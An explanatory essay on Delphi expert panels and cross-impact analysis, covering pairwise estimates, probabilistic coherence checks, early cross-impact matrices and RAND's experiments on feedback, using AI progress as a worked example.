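# Delphi panels and estimates of how AI developments affect one another

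## How Delphi panels work and what a pairwise estimate is

A Delphi panel is a group of experts who answer the same questions over several rounds. They answer anonymously, and between rounds the organisers show them a summary of the group's answers. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, devised the method in the early 1950s for questions that nobody had enough data or theory to answer by calculation. Technology forecasters took it up in the 1960s and still use it. Japan's national technology surveys, which Daye (2018) describes, have used it since 1971.

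Most Delphi questions concern one thing at a time, such as the year in which a technology will arrive. Some research teams ask the harder question of how one development would change another. For example, if AI systems take over much of AI research, how much more likely does a sharp acceleration of AI progress become? An answer is called a pairwise estimate. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, suggest that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that performs at least as well as people on a wide range of cognitive tasks) should collect both sorts of judgement. They strongly recommend the Delphi technique for forecasting how likely events are, and merely encourage a related method, cross-impact analysis, for forecasting how events affect one another.

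### The procedure and the reasons for it

*The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) dates the central idea, repeated questioning with controlled feedback, to work that Dalkey and Olaf Helmer did at RAND in 1953. In their first experiment, according to *Delphi Process* (Brown, 1968), seven experts filled in five questionnaires, about a week apart, on which industries to bomb and how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The largest answer was about 100 times the smallest in the first round and about three times the smallest in the last. Dalkey and Helmer published their account about ten years later, in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (1963).

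The method has four features, which are easiest to understand as fixes for problems with committee meetings. The first is anonymity: panellists reply in private, and nobody learns who gave which answer. Dalkey worried about the member who talks most, because psychologists had found that this person sways the group and that how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know. Anonymity also lets people drop an opinion privately.

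Delphi panels also run in rounds. The organisers ask the question again so that panellists can take account of something they overlooked. Dalkey treats rounds and feedback as a single feature, while *Lessons Learned from a Two-Round Delphi-based Scenario Study* (Schmalz, Spinler and Ringbeck, 2021) lists them separately, as most handbooks now do.

Controlled feedback means that the organisers decide what information panellists receive from one another. They usually share the median answer, the range that holds the middle half of the answers, and a short list of anonymous reasons. This is meant to remove what Dalkey called noise, the large part of committee discussion that serves the interests of members or the group and doesn't help solve the problem.

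Finally, the organisers compute the group's answer, normally as the median of the last round. Panellists don't have to agree, and every panellist's answer counts towards the result. Dalkey (1967) wrote in *Delphi* that "a spread of opinions on the final round is the normal outcome". Panellists who see that they are far from the median still feel some pressure to conform.

### Three ways to ask about a pair

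A pairwise estimate concerns an ordered pair of developments, A and B, and the effect of A on B. Both must be things that a judge could check by a stated date, which "the pace of AI progress" is not as it stands. The first large Delphi study had this problem. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) put four questionnaires to each of six panels, on subjects from automation to weapons, and 82 people answered at least one. They later thought that perhaps a majority of their questions had been ambiguous, and they regretted asking for the dates of developments that happen gradually.

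Let A be "by the end of 2028, AI systems carry out, without human help, research projects that would take a skilled researcher a month". Let B be "an agreed index of AI capability rises by at least twice as many points in 2029 and 2030 as in 2025 and 2026". A research team could ask about this pair in three common ways.

A **conditional probability**, written P(B|A), is the chance of B given that A happens. An answer of 25 per cent does not yet give the effect of A, because the effect appears only against a baseline. If the same panellist puts the overall chance of B at 10 per cent, then A raises it by 15 points, or two and a half times. If the panellist also gives A a chance of 20 per cent, the rest is arithmetic:

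P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

0.10 = 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × P(B|not A)

The chance of B without A must be 6.25 per cent. Panellists who answer all these questions separately often give figures that don't fit this kind of arithmetic, which makes their answers incoherent.

A conditional probability does not show whether A causes B. A surge of spending on computing could bring about both A and B, and P(B|A) would then be high even if A did nothing for B. The factor of two and a half is also the same in both directions, since P(B|A)/P(B) always equals P(A|B)/P(A). Organisers who want the effect of A *on* B have to specify the direction in the question, for instance by asking panellists to imagine that somebody brings A about while everything else stays as they expect. Putting A before B in time, as here, helps with the direction but does not rule out a common cause.

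An **impact score** is a signed number for the effect of development A on development B, often from −3 (A strongly hinders B) to +3 (A strongly promotes B). Such scores are attractive because panellists can give one in seconds. But they have no unit, so one panellist's +2 may mean a rise in B's probability from 10 to 25 per cent and another's a rise from 10 to 60. No one can use the laws of probability to check either score.

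Gordon and Helmer collected an early version of such scores. Their panel on war prevention rated proposed measures on how effective they would be if adopted and, separately, on how likely they were to be adopted. Their automation panel rated ten measures against unemployment on effectiveness, desirability and probability, and the three sets of ratings were highly correlated. The best measures may really have been the most likely, but the ratings would also correlate if people rated the measures they liked as effective. An impact score offers little protection against this bias.

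A **shift in timing** is the difference between the date a panellist expects B if A happens and the date they expect it if A does not happen. In the 1964 study, for example, the weapons panel dated each new weapon system twice, once assuming that work went on as usual and once assuming a crash programme. For more than half of the systems, the crash programme at least halved the expected wait.

The panellists then gave a date with no assumption attached, and the precision of their forecasts (the inverse of the range that held the middle half of the answers) typically fell by 30 per cent. Gordon and Helmer attributed this to the panellists also having to guess whether anyone would start a crash programme. This seems a decent argument for conditional questions in general, because they remove one source of disagreement.

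Shifts in timing work badly for developments that may never happen. For the direct linking of human brains to computers, the upper quartile of the 1964 science panel's answers was "never", and a shift can't be calculated from that. Shifts are also awkward when B is a trend, because the organisers first have to pick a milestone on the trend, and a different milestone may well give a different shift.

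### One question through its rounds

Brown describes how a panel answers one question, about the world's population in 2000, over four questionnaires. In the first, the panellists give a number. In the second, they see the median and the range of the middle half of the answers, revise their number if they wish, and give their reasons. In the third, they read a summary of those reasons and can criticise them. In the fourth, they read the criticisms and can revise their number one last time. Many teams now use fewer rounds. Schmalz and colleagues used two and let panellists add comments to their ratings.

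Suppose eight panellists in a two-round study receive this question: "Assume that A happens. What is the probability, in per cent, that B happens?", with A and B spelled out as above. Each panellist also gives a reason. The first-round answers, invented for this example, are 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 and 80.

The median is the middle answer or, when the number of answers is even, the point halfway between the two middle ones. Here the middle answers are 20 and 30, so the median is 25. The lower quartile is the median of the lower half of the answers (5, 10, 15, 20), which is 12.5. The upper quartile is the median of the upper half (30, 40, 60, 80), which is 50. The interquartile range is the distance between the two quartiles, 37.5 points.

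Some software interpolates between answers instead and would return 13.75 and 45 for the same panel, a range of 31.25. Both rules are valid, but with eight people the choice between them changes the result by six points, so a research team should say which one it used.

The organisers send back the median, the two quartiles and the reasons panellists gave for their estimates. One panellist with a low estimate has argued that experiments need computing power and that additional researchers, whether human or AI, would have to wait for the same machines, while another with a high estimate has argued that each improved system speeds up work on the next. The panellists then answer the question again.

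| | Answers (per cent) | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Interquartile range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 60, 80 | 12.5 | 25 | 50 | 37.5 | 32.5 |
| Round 2 | 10, 15, 20, 20, 25, 30, 40, 80 | 17.5 | 22.5 | 35 | 17.5 | 30 |

The interquartile range has fallen by more than half, while the median has hardly changed. Forecasters call this convergence, but it may not bring the group closer to the truth. The panellist who answered 80 has kept that answer, which no longer shows in the interquartile range. The range would still be 17.5 if this person had answered 41 or 100. Anyone worried about runaway progress would want to read that answer and the argument behind it, but a report that gives only the median and interquartile range includes neither. The mean still reflects the answer slightly, since it stays well above the median.

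In *Analysis of the Future*, Helmer (1967) explains that the RAND organisers required a reason from anyone whose revised answer lay outside the interquartile range. People without strong convictions then moved towards the median, while those who thought they had a good argument tended to keep their answers and defend them. Some of the narrowing in the range of answers may therefore come from the panellists who cared least about their first answer. Helmer also mentions a few panels that split into two camps. In a split panel, the median can be a figure that no panellist believes. For example, if four panellists answer 10 per cent and four answer 70, the median is 40.

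The organisers decide when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds in advance, as RAND did, or stop when the answers have settled or the spread has dropped below some threshold. The choice can change the result. One item in *An exploration of the use of simple statistics to measure consensus* had a median importance of 4 in each of three rounds, but the standard deviation, another measure of spread, fell from 2.50 to 1.45 and then rose to 1.78. In the second round every panellist ticked "agree". In the third, 67 per cent ticked "agree", 25 per cent ticked "strongly agree" and 8 per cent had no opinion. A team that stopped as soon as the panel was unanimous would have reported a consensus that the next round partly undid.

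It can be hard to tell afterwards why a panel's answers changed. Helmer's main example asks when a machine will comprehend standard IQ tests and score above 150. The first answers ranged from 1975 to 2100. The final median was 1990, with an interquartile range of 1985 to 2000, and Helmer supposes that convincing arguments changed the panelists' answers.

The original report gives a messier picture. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question along the way. In the last questionnaire they also added a note that "comprehend" meant only the ability to respond to printed questions, and between the third and fourth questionnaires the range fell from 40 years to 16. Panellists who had disagreed about the meaning of a word no longer had to. How much of the narrowing came from the note and how much from the arguments, nobody can now tell. (The year 2000 passed without such a machine.)

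### When a small range counts as consensus

Von der Gracht (2012), in *Consensus measurement in Delphi studies*, notes that consensus is not the aim of the technique. Research teams still measure it, and they commonly declare consensus when the interquartile range of the panel's answers is small enough. On a five-point scale, many accept a range of 1 point or less.

How strict that threshold is depends on the scale. A range of 1 covers a quarter of the four points between 1 and 5, but only a sixth of the six points between −3 and +3. On a percentage scale, a quarter is 25 points and a sixth is about 16.7, so the second-round range of 17.5 in the table would meet the first standard and narrowly miss the second.

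Percentage-point ranges can also mislead near the ends of the scale. If a panel's quartiles are 1 and 10 per cent, the interquartile range is only 9 points, which looks like close agreement. But the upper quartile is ten times the lower, and for a catastrophe that difference may be most of what a decision-maker needs to know.

Forecast dates have no natural scale for judging how closely a panel agrees. Gordon and Helmer found that the interquartile range of a forecast was on average about as long as the time until the event. For something 36 years off, the middle half of the answers would typically run from 24 to 60 years ahead. If agreement required a range of ten years or less, most near developments would meet the threshold and most distant ones would not, however well the panel reasoned.

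Gordon and Helmer set no numerical threshold for consensus and used their own judgement. They counted reliable weather forecasts among the items with a reasonable consensus, although the quartiles, 1972 and 1988, were 16 years apart. They told the panel that the agreed answer was "not within 5 but within 35 years".

Researchers should set the consensus threshold before they collect answers. Schifano and Niederberger (2024) reviewed 287 Delphi studies in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus* and could confirm that researchers had done this in only 36 per cent of them. In 61 per cent, the timing was unclear or unreported. In the second round above, a team that chose its threshold after seeing the answers could report consensus by setting it at 20 points, or no consensus by setting it at 15.

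Even a very small range shows only that the panellists gave similar answers. Each of them may still be very unsure, and a single number does not show how unsure they are.

### How the number of questions grows

Each development can affect every other, and the effect of A on B needs a separate question from the effect of B on A, so n developments give n(n−1) ordered pairs. Ten developments give 90 pairs and 24 give 552. At two minutes per pair, a panellist would spend three hours on ten developments in the first round, or more than 18 hours on 24. If panellists estimate conditional probabilities, they also need to answer a baseline question for each development, which brings the totals to 100 and 576 questions.

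Ordinary Delphi studies ask for far fewer estimates than pairwise ones. Schmalz and colleagues, who studied the future of door-to-door air travel, cut 51 draft statements to 17 before going to their panel, because long questionnaires make panellists drop out. Each panellist rated the 17 statements for probability, impact and desirability, or 51 ratings per round. A pairwise study of the same statements would need 272 estimates, one for each ordered pair.

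Organisers can instead divide the pairs among the experts, but each pair then gets fewer answers. If 24 experts each took a quarter of the 552 pairs, each expert would still have 138 questions, and each pair would get six answers. If the quartiles are taken as the medians of the lower and upper halves of those six answers, each quartile is one person's answer.

Pairwise estimates cover developments two at a time, so they can't record the joint effect of two developments on a third. For example, automated research and cheap computing might each have little effect on the pace of progress alone but a large effect together. Asking for the joint effect of every two developments on every third would take 360 more questions for ten developments and 6,072 more for 24.

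## The first cross-impact matrices and the test of coherence, 1968 to 1972

Critics of the early Delphi studies objected that the panels forecast developments one at a time, although most developments affect one another. Theodore Gordon, who had run RAND's long-range forecasting study with Helmer, answered them in 1968 by making the first cross-impact matrix with a new co-author, Hayward. They listed the same future events down the side and along the top of a table, and wrote in each cell how the event in that row would change the probability of the event in that column.

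Schindler's *Development and Evaluation of Cross-Impact Analysis as a Crisis Decision-Aid* (1979) traces the method to a forecasting game for the Kaiser Corporation, in which players tried out ways of allocating resources. According to the Millennium Project's *Cross-Impact Method*, a later account by Gordon, the first computer programs worked almost exactly like the game.

### Gordon and Hayward's matrix

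Gordon and Hayward took their events from the literature, interviews with experts and their own opinions, and gave each event a date and an initial probability. For each ordered pair of events, A and B, they supposed that A was certain to happen and estimated whether it would promote or hinder B, how strongly, and after what delay. They also noted whether A was a likely or a necessary predecessor of B, so that the computer could deal with necessary predecessors first.

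A formula turned these estimates into a new probability for B. Rearranged from Schindler's account, it is:

P′(B) = P(B) + d × S × (t − m)/t × P(B) × (1 − P(B))

P(B) is the probability of B before A happens and P′(B) is the probability afterwards. The direction d is +1 if A promotes B and −1 if A hinders it. S is the strength, from 0 to 1, t is the length of the forecast period and m is the time at which A happens. (Schindler writes the formula as a quadratic, aP² + (1 − a)P, with a positive a for promoting events. That must be a slip, because a positive a lowers the probability.)

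Suppose that B has a probability of 30 per cent, and that A promotes it with strength 0.8 and happens halfway through the period. Then:

P′(B) = 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.384

So B rises to 38.4 per cent. Had A happened at the very end of the period, B would have stayed at 30.

Gordon and Hayward chose this curve because it was convenient and looked about right, and they suggested that others try different ones. It keeps every probability between 0 and 1, but it also limits how much one event can change the probability of another. Selwyn Enzer, a forecaster at the Institute for the Future, thought this limit arbitrary. The largest possible change is 25 percentage points, and only an event that starts at 50 per cent can change that much. P′(B) can never exceed P(B) × (2 − P(B)), so no single event can double the probability of another. If automated research raised the chance of a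 sharp acceleration in AI progress from 10 to 25 per cent, the matrix could not represent it, because the formula allows a rise to only 19 per cent.

The computer then ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In each run, it picked an event, used a random draw to determine whether the event happened, adjusted the probabilities of the events still undecided, and repeated these steps until none were left. After 1,000 runs, an event's final probability was the share of runs in which it had happened.

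Gordon and Hayward tried the method on a decision the US government had already made, the deployment of the Minuteman missile, and on the future of transport. They supplied all the estimates themselves, without a panel. In the transport study, the probability of fast underground trains rose more than that of any other future mode, which they attributed to changing customer preferences, social customs and technical innovations. They also showed how to test a policy by raising the initial probabilities of the events it would support, running the simulation again and comparing the results.

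Neither case provides much evidence about whether the method forecasts well, because the people who made the Minuteman estimates already knew what had happened, and there was nothing to check the transport estimates against.

Another problem is that Gordon and Hayward left all the other probabilities unchanged when an event failed to happen in a run. Suppose that A, in the example above, has a 50 per cent chance of happening halfway through the period, and that the computer always decides A before B. B rises to 38.4 per cent in half of the runs and stays at 30 in the other half, so on average it happens in 34.2 per cent of them. If the estimator's 30 per cent already allowed for the chance that A might happen, the computer has counted A's effect twice. To keep B's overall probability at 30 per cent, it would have to fall to 21.6 per cent whenever A fails to happen.

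The rise to 34.2 is correct only if the 30 per cent was the event's probability if A did not occur. Enzer complained that the method left this unclear. An event with many promoters and few hindrances will gain probability in such a simulation even if every initial estimate was perfect, which may explain some of the underground trains' gain. Gordon and Hayward called their own treatment of non-events an oversimplification that others could easily fix. They also recommended that future users get their estimates from a consensus-building method such as Delphi.

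### Enzer brings in a Delphi panel

Enzer (1970) took up that recommendation in *Delphi and Cross-Impact Techniques*. He kept the quadratic formula and still ignored non-events, but he got both the list of events and the estimates from a Delphi panel. This gave him a spread of opinion for every cell of the matrix, which Gordon and Hayward lacked. He measured the spread as the interquartile range or as one standard deviation either side of the mean.

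Enzer measured an event's dominance, or how much it changes the other events, by summing the absolute values in its row. For its sensitivity, or how much the other events change it, Enzer summed the values in its column with their signs. Keeping the signs seems a mistake if the aim is to find events that respond to others. If the only values in an event's column are +0.8 and −0.8, they sum to zero, the same as for an event that nothing affects.

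Enzer took a wide spread along a row to mean that the panel was unsure how that event would affect the others, and a wide spread down a column to mean that it was unsure how the others would affect that event. He combined these measures with ratings of importance to advise planners. An important event that the others hardly affect needs direct intervention, while planners might influence one that is sensitive to the others indirectly. Very uncertain relationships need closer study before any decision is made. Treating a wide spread as a reason for closer study is reasonable, since panellists who disagree can't all be right.

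In his next study, *Cross-Impact Techniques in Technology Assessment* (1971), Enzer dropped the quadratic formula and asked for probabilities directly. According to Schindler, Enzer kept only the events that respondents rated most important, to limit the number of questions. Respondents estimated each event's initial probability, assuming that nobody deliberately intervened to change the course of events, and rated how desirable the event was. Then, for each of the other events, they estimated the new probability if that other event happened and, where they could, if it did not.

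Enzer used odds to carry these answers through a simulation. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20 per cent chance means odds of 0.25. If another event multiplies those odds by 20, they become 5, which is a probability of 83 per cent. The quadratic formula could not have raised the probability from 20 per cent to more than 36 per cent.

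Enzer also assumed that the multiplier stays the same whatever has happened before. If event A raises the probability of event B from 30 to 60 per cent, it raises the odds from 0.43 to 1.5, a factor of 3.5. If a third event has already lowered B's probability to 10 per cent, A still multiplies the odds by 3.5, raising the probability to 28 per cent. The panel therefore doesn't have to answer a question about every combination of events, but the assumption is a strong one, and panellists have no chance to say whether they agree with it.

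### What a coherent set of answers looks like

When panellists answer in probabilities, their answers must follow the laws of probability. Above all, the overall probability of event B must be the average of its probabilities with and without event A, weighted by how likely A is.

Suppose a panel gives A a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.3, and says that B has a probability of 0.6 if A happens. Out of 100 equally likely futures, A happens in 40, and B also happens in 24 of those (60 per cent). The numbers of futures with only A, only B or neither follow by subtraction.

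| | B happens | B does not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A happens | 24 | 16 | 40 |
| A does not happen | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

B happens in 6 of the 60 futures without A, so P(B|not A) must be 0.1. A happens in 24 of the 30 futures with B, so P(A|B) must be 0.8. If the panel answers 0.5 for P(A|B), it contradicts itself, because that answer implies 15 futures with both A and B, while its other answers imply 24.

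The initial probabilities alone limit the conditional ones. If A has a probability of 0.4 and B a probability of 0.3, P(B|A) can be anything from 0 to 0.75. Above 0.75, B would have to happen with A more often than it happens at all. The limits are much tighter for likely events. If A has a probability of 0.9 and B a probability of 0.8, P(B|A) must be between 0.78 and 0.89. A panellist who writes down 0.95 because they think A strongly promotes B has given an impossible answer.

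The individual probabilities of two developments and one conditional probability between them determine all the other probabilities for the pair, so half of the conditional questions are redundant. Schindler credits this observation to Jackson and Lawton's *Some probability problems associated with cross-impact analysis* (1976). Ten developments would need 45 conditional questions instead of 90, and 24 would need 276 instead of 552. A research team can shorten the questionnaire or ask the redundant questions anyway to catch mistakes.

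But the redundant questions only catch mistakes if panellists understand them as the research team does. Mitchell and Tydeman, who developed a rival version of the method in the 1970s, found that conditional questions often confused participants, many of whom took "if A occurs" to mean "if A occurs first". If the panel that answered 0.5 read the question that way, its answers may have been coherent.

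To see this, consider 700 equally likely futures. In 150 of them, A happens and B follows. In 100, only A happens. In 30, B happens and A follows. In another 30, only B happens, and in the remaining 390, neither happens. A happens in 280 of the 700 futures, or 40 per cent, and B happens in 210, or 30 per cent. Among the 250 futures in which A comes first, B follows in 150, which is 0.6. Among the 60 in which B comes first, A follows in 30, which is 0.5. These four figures match the panel's four answers.

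An organiser who finds a contradiction should check the wording before blaming the panel. Turoff, and later Enzer and a colleague named Alter, concluded that ordinary conditional probabilities don't suit causal questions.

### What to do with a contradiction

Enzer's solution was mechanical. He trusted the direction of the respondents' answers but not their exact size, and changed the answers as little as possible. Suppose the panel that put A at 0.4 and B at 0.3 had put P(B|A) at 0.9. Then P(B|not A) would have to be −0.1, which is impossible. Enzer's program would set it to 0 and recompute P(B|A) as 0.75. This always gives usable numbers for the pair, but it leaves the initial probabilities unchanged, and the respondent may have been wrong about those. Someone who is quite sure that B nearly always follows A has perhaps underestimated the probability of B.

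Gordon and Hayward had run their simulation without checking that its probabilities were consistent. In *An Elementary Cross-Impact Model* (1972), Dalkey took a more systematic approach using conditional probabilities. He first defined a consistent system of probabilities, then addressed how to resolve inconsistencies, and finally turned to scenarios.

Conditional answers can be tested against one another without looking at the initial probabilities. In any coherent set, P(A) × P(B|A) equals P(B) × P(A|B), because both are the chance that A and B both happen, so P(A)/P(B) equals P(A|B)/P(B|A). A panel that answers 0.5 for A given B and 0.6 for B given A implies that A is five-sixths as likely as B, but its initial probabilities made A more likely than B.

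Conditional answers about three developments can contradict one another. If the answers about A and B imply that A is half as likely as B, and the answers about B and C imply that B and C are equally likely, then to be consistent, the answers about A and C must imply that A is half as likely as C.

Finding the contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong. In the running example, combining the initial probabilities with P(B|A) puts the chance of both events at 0.24, while combining them with P(A|B) puts it at 0.15. One could keep the initial probabilities and split the difference at 0.195, which changes P(B|A) from 0.6 to 0.49 and P(A|B) from 0.5 to 0.65. Or one could keep both conditional answers, leave A at 0.4 and raise B from 0.3 to 0.48. Both repairs are coherent, but they give very different probabilities for B. The arithmetic favours neither, so it seems better to show the panellist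 the conflict and ask which answers to revise.

Murray Turoff, who worked on forecasting and computers for the US government, assumed in *An Alternative Approach to Cross Impact Analysis* (1972) that a person's estimates are consistent in that person's own terms, whether or not they obey the usual rules for conditional probabilities. A computer program built a model from those estimates and showed the respondent how it behaved, for instance when one event became more likely. The respondent could then change the estimates until the model behaved as expected.

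Turoff's model works with log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, written here as L. A probability of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, 90 per cent has about 2.2 and 10 per cent about −2.2. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so effects can be added together without ever producing a probability below 0 or above 1. The effect of A on B is:

C = [L(probability of B if A happens) − L(P(B))] / (1 − P(A))

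The division is needed because P(B) already allows for some chance of A. If A had a 40 per cent chance to begin with, learning that it will happen adds only the remaining 60 per cent of its full effect on B. Each event also has a constant that represents everything not on the list.

For the running example, the log-odds of 0.6 are 0.41 and those of 0.3 are −0.85. Dividing the difference, 1.25, by 0.6 gives an effect of A on B of about 2.09. The panel's other answer, that A has a probability of 0.5 if B happens, gives an effect of B on A of about 0.58. Turoff's model accepts both. A may well affect B more than B affects A, and a method that is supposed to describe causes ought to allow for that. Coherent conditional probabilities don't allow for it, because they make the difference in log-odds between "with" and "without" the same in both directions.

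The drawback is that the model's results can break the ordinary rules of probability without anyone noticing. It puts the chance of B without A at about 15.7 per cent, where the rule in the previous part requires 10. The weighted average of 60 and 15.7 per cent is 33.4, which doesn't match the panel's own estimate of 30 for B. Schindler doubted that anybody could supply a consistent set of estimates for a complex problem on demand. Mitchell and Tydeman thought that if people answer as though one event comes first, the question should be worded that way. I find Mitchell and Tydeman's point persuasive, because Turoff's approach makes a careless answer look the same as a considered one.

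Turoff also replaced the random runs. His program found the event whose probability was closest to 0 or 1, set that probability to whichever was nearer, updated the probabilities of the other events, and repeated this until every event was settled. This produced one scenario instead of a thousand. Schindler objected that the most likely event may not happen first, or at all, especially in a crisis that surprises everyone.

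Later probabilistic versions try to prevent contradictions during the questioning. In *Using cross-impact analysis for probabilistic risk assessment*, Salo, Tosoni and colleagues (2021) define the cross-impact of two events as P(A|B)/P(A), the factor by which A's probability changes if B is known to happen. In the running example, the coherent answers give 0.8/0.4 = 2. The ratio is the same for B given A (0.6/0.3), so one question per pair is enough.

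Respondents can give a range instead of a single number. Each answer then constrains the joint distribution, which lists the probability of every possible combination of outcomes. Before each new question, a program calculates the lowest and highest values consistent with all the earlier answers. If A has a probability of 0.4 and B has a probability of 0.3, for example, the ratio can't exceed 2.5.

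Salo and colleagues designed this method for risks such as those of nuclear waste repositories, where an underestimate could be disastrous. They therefore compute upper and lower bounds on the overall risk from everything the respondent has said, rather than from a few selected scenarios. They criticize methods that don't use probabilities, such as the cross-impact balances that Weimer-Jehle describes in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (2009).

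Checking each answer as it is given avoids having to sort out a hundred inconsistent answers at the end, but it favors earlier answers. If a respondent's first answer was a poor guess, the program may rule out a well-considered tenth answer, so respondents need to be able to go back and change earlier ones. The ratio is also symmetrical, so it can't record that A affects B more than B affects A.

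### Coherent experts with incoherent medians

All these checks apply to one set of answers. A Delphi panel produces many sets, and the organisers usually take the median answer to each question separately. These medians can be incoherent even if every panellist's own answers are coherent, as these three invented experts show.

| | A | B if A happens | B if A does not happen | B overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
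| Expert 1 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Expert 3 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.23 |
| Median | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.26 |

The last column follows from the other three. For the first expert, it is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Applying the same formula to the medians gives 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, which is well above the median of the experts' own values and higher than any individual expert's value.

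This happens because the median expert on one question may not be the median expert on another, and because each expert's answers are related. The first expert thinks that A would help B enormously but probably won't happen, while the third thinks that A will almost certainly happen and would hinder B. Taking each median separately combines a middling chance of A with a strong effect of A, and loses the experts' reasons for offsetting one against the other.

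Feedback can make matters worse. Suppose the organisers ask all four questions and send back the four medians. If all three experts move to the median on every question, the interquartile ranges fall to zero, and the panel agrees completely on a set of probabilities that can't all be true.

Taking the mean of each separate answer doesn't solve the problem either, because those means imply 0.40 for B, while the mean of the experts' own values is 0.26. Organisers can get consistent group probabilities by turning each expert's answers into the four cells of a table like the one for the 100 futures, then averaging each cell across the experts. The group then gives A a probability of 0.53, and gives B 0.41 if A happens, 0.09 if it doesn't, and 0.26 overall. But one extreme expert can pull an average a long way, which is why Delphi organisers liked medians. Organisers who only want the overall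 chance of B can calculate it for each expert and take the median of the results.

### Why pairs don't fix the whole picture

A complete and coherent set of pairwise estimates still leaves much undetermined. For example, two neighbouring countries might each decide independently, with even odds, whether to adopt a new electrical standard (decisions A and B). A trade agreement between them on electrical goods (C) also has a probability of 50 per cent.

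One expert thinks the agreement has nothing to do with the standards. A second thinks the countries will sign exactly when their standards match, because an agreement is easy then. A third thinks they will sign exactly when their standards differ, because they need one only then.

| What happens | Unrelated | Sign if standards match | Sign if standards differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 12.5% | 25% | 0% |
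| A and B only | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
| A and C only | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
| B and C only | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |
| A only | 12.5% | 25% | 0% |
| B only | 12.5% | 25% | 0% |
| C only | 12.5% | 25% | 0% |
| None | 12.5% | 0% | 25% |

All three experts would fill in the cross-impact matrix identically, giving each development a probability of 50 per cent that stays at 50 if any one of the others happens. But if both countries adopt the standard, the first expert puts the chance of an agreement at 50 per cent, the second at 100 and the third at 0.

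A simulation has to fill this gap with an assumption. Enzer's constant multiplier, for instance, makes the effect of A on C the same whether or not B has happened. Every multiplier in this example is 1, so all three developments would occur together in about 12.5 per cent of the runs, whichever expert had supplied the matrix. With 1,000 runs, the random error in that figure is about one percentage point, but more runs can't correct the assumption.

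Dalkey pointed out that pairwise estimates therefore can't give the relative likelihood of whole scenarios. Forecasters would have to ask about larger combinations or find a better assumption. Turoff openly ignored the larger combinations, "hoping that the three- or four-way interactions are small", though he derived a measure of the error this might cause. The number of missing values grows quickly with the number of developments. The joint distribution of ten developments takes 1,023 independent numbers, and the initial probabilities and pairs supply 55 of them.

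Pairwise estimates can also have the opposite problem and fit no joint distribution. Suppose that three companies compete for a single contract and a panellist gives each a 50 per cent chance. Any two of these estimates are coherent, since one of the two companies could be certain to win, but all three together are impossible because they add up to 150 per cent. A pair-by-pair check of the matrix, like Enzer's, would accept these answers. Salo and colleagues' method would reject them because it tests each answer against the joint distribution.

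When the pairwise estimates are consistent, forecasters can report the range of joint probabilities they allow. Jackson and Lawton proposed replacing the random runs with bounds on the chance that several events all happen or all fail to happen. In the two-country example, the pairwise estimates allow a chance of anywhere from 0 to 25 per cent that all three developments happen.

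## What feedback does to estimates, from RAND's experiments to a 2026 AI panel

Estimates can be consistent with the laws of probability and still be wrong. Delphi organisers hope that feedback moves a panel's answers closer to the truth, but they can directly observe only that the answers move closer to one another. To tell whether panellists are learning or conforming, an experimenter needs to ask questions with known answers or give deliberately false feedback.

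### Almanac questions

In the spring and summer of 1968, Dalkey and five colleagues at RAND paid students, mostly from UCLA, to answer almanac questions. One asked how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, and another how many women marines there were at the end of the Second World War. The students didn't know the answers but knew enough to make a sensible guess. Most groups had between 11 and 30 members and answered 20 questions. Between rounds, they saw the median and quartiles of their group's answers. There were ten or eleven experiments (Dalkey's report gives both figures), with more than 300 questions in all.

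First-round answers to the same question often differed by a factor of more than a hundred. Second-round answers were much closer together, and *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) describes the spread as falling steadily from round to round.

Accuracy improved much less. The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 of 220 questions (40 per cent), moved further away on 51 (23 per cent) and did not change on 80. None of the 11 groups worsened on more questions than it improved on, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Dalkey nevertheless called the improvement "not particularly impressive".

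To test whether the students had improved just by thinking again, he had two groups answer twice without feedback. In the group that waited a day between rounds, nine medians improved and nine got worse. In the group that waited half an hour, four improved and seven got worse. So thinking again did not help by itself. He then gave both groups feedback before a third round and reported a definite improvement. His figures support this only for the half-hour group, where nine medians improved and five got worse. In the other group, six improved and six got worse.

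He also compared Delphi with ordinary discussion. Two groups of five graduate students each answered 20 questions, half by discussion and half by questionnaire, and the questionnaire gave the better answer on 13 of the 20. That difference is too small to rule out luck. In a second experiment, 23 people first answered twice with feedback and then discussed the questions in groups of two or three. The feedback improved eight medians and worsened four, while the discussion improved nine and worsened eight.

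In one experiment, exchanging reasons, which most Delphi organisers regard as central to the method, improved accuracy no more than seeing the numbers alone. Students whose second-round answers lay outside the first-round quartiles had to explain them, and everyone in their group read a summary of the explanations before the third round. A control group saw only the numbers.

This is weaker evidence against feeding back reasons than it looks, because it rests on 20 questions and the students could offer one another only more guesses. Dalkey pointed out that none of his experiments fed back hard information. An expert on a technical panel can mention a measurement that the others haven't seen, but no student could do that when the question was about telephones in Africa. The usual advice to forecasters today is to run two or three rounds and feed back everyone's justifications along with the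 averages.

### What a narrow spread is worth

Dalkey used the first-round answers to test whether groups whose members agree more are also more accurate. He measured error as the absolute value of the natural logarithm of the median divided by the true answer, so a median of twice the true answer and a median of half of it both count as 0.69. The correlation between the spread of a group's answers and its error was 0.26, which means spread accounts for about 7 per cent of the variation in error.

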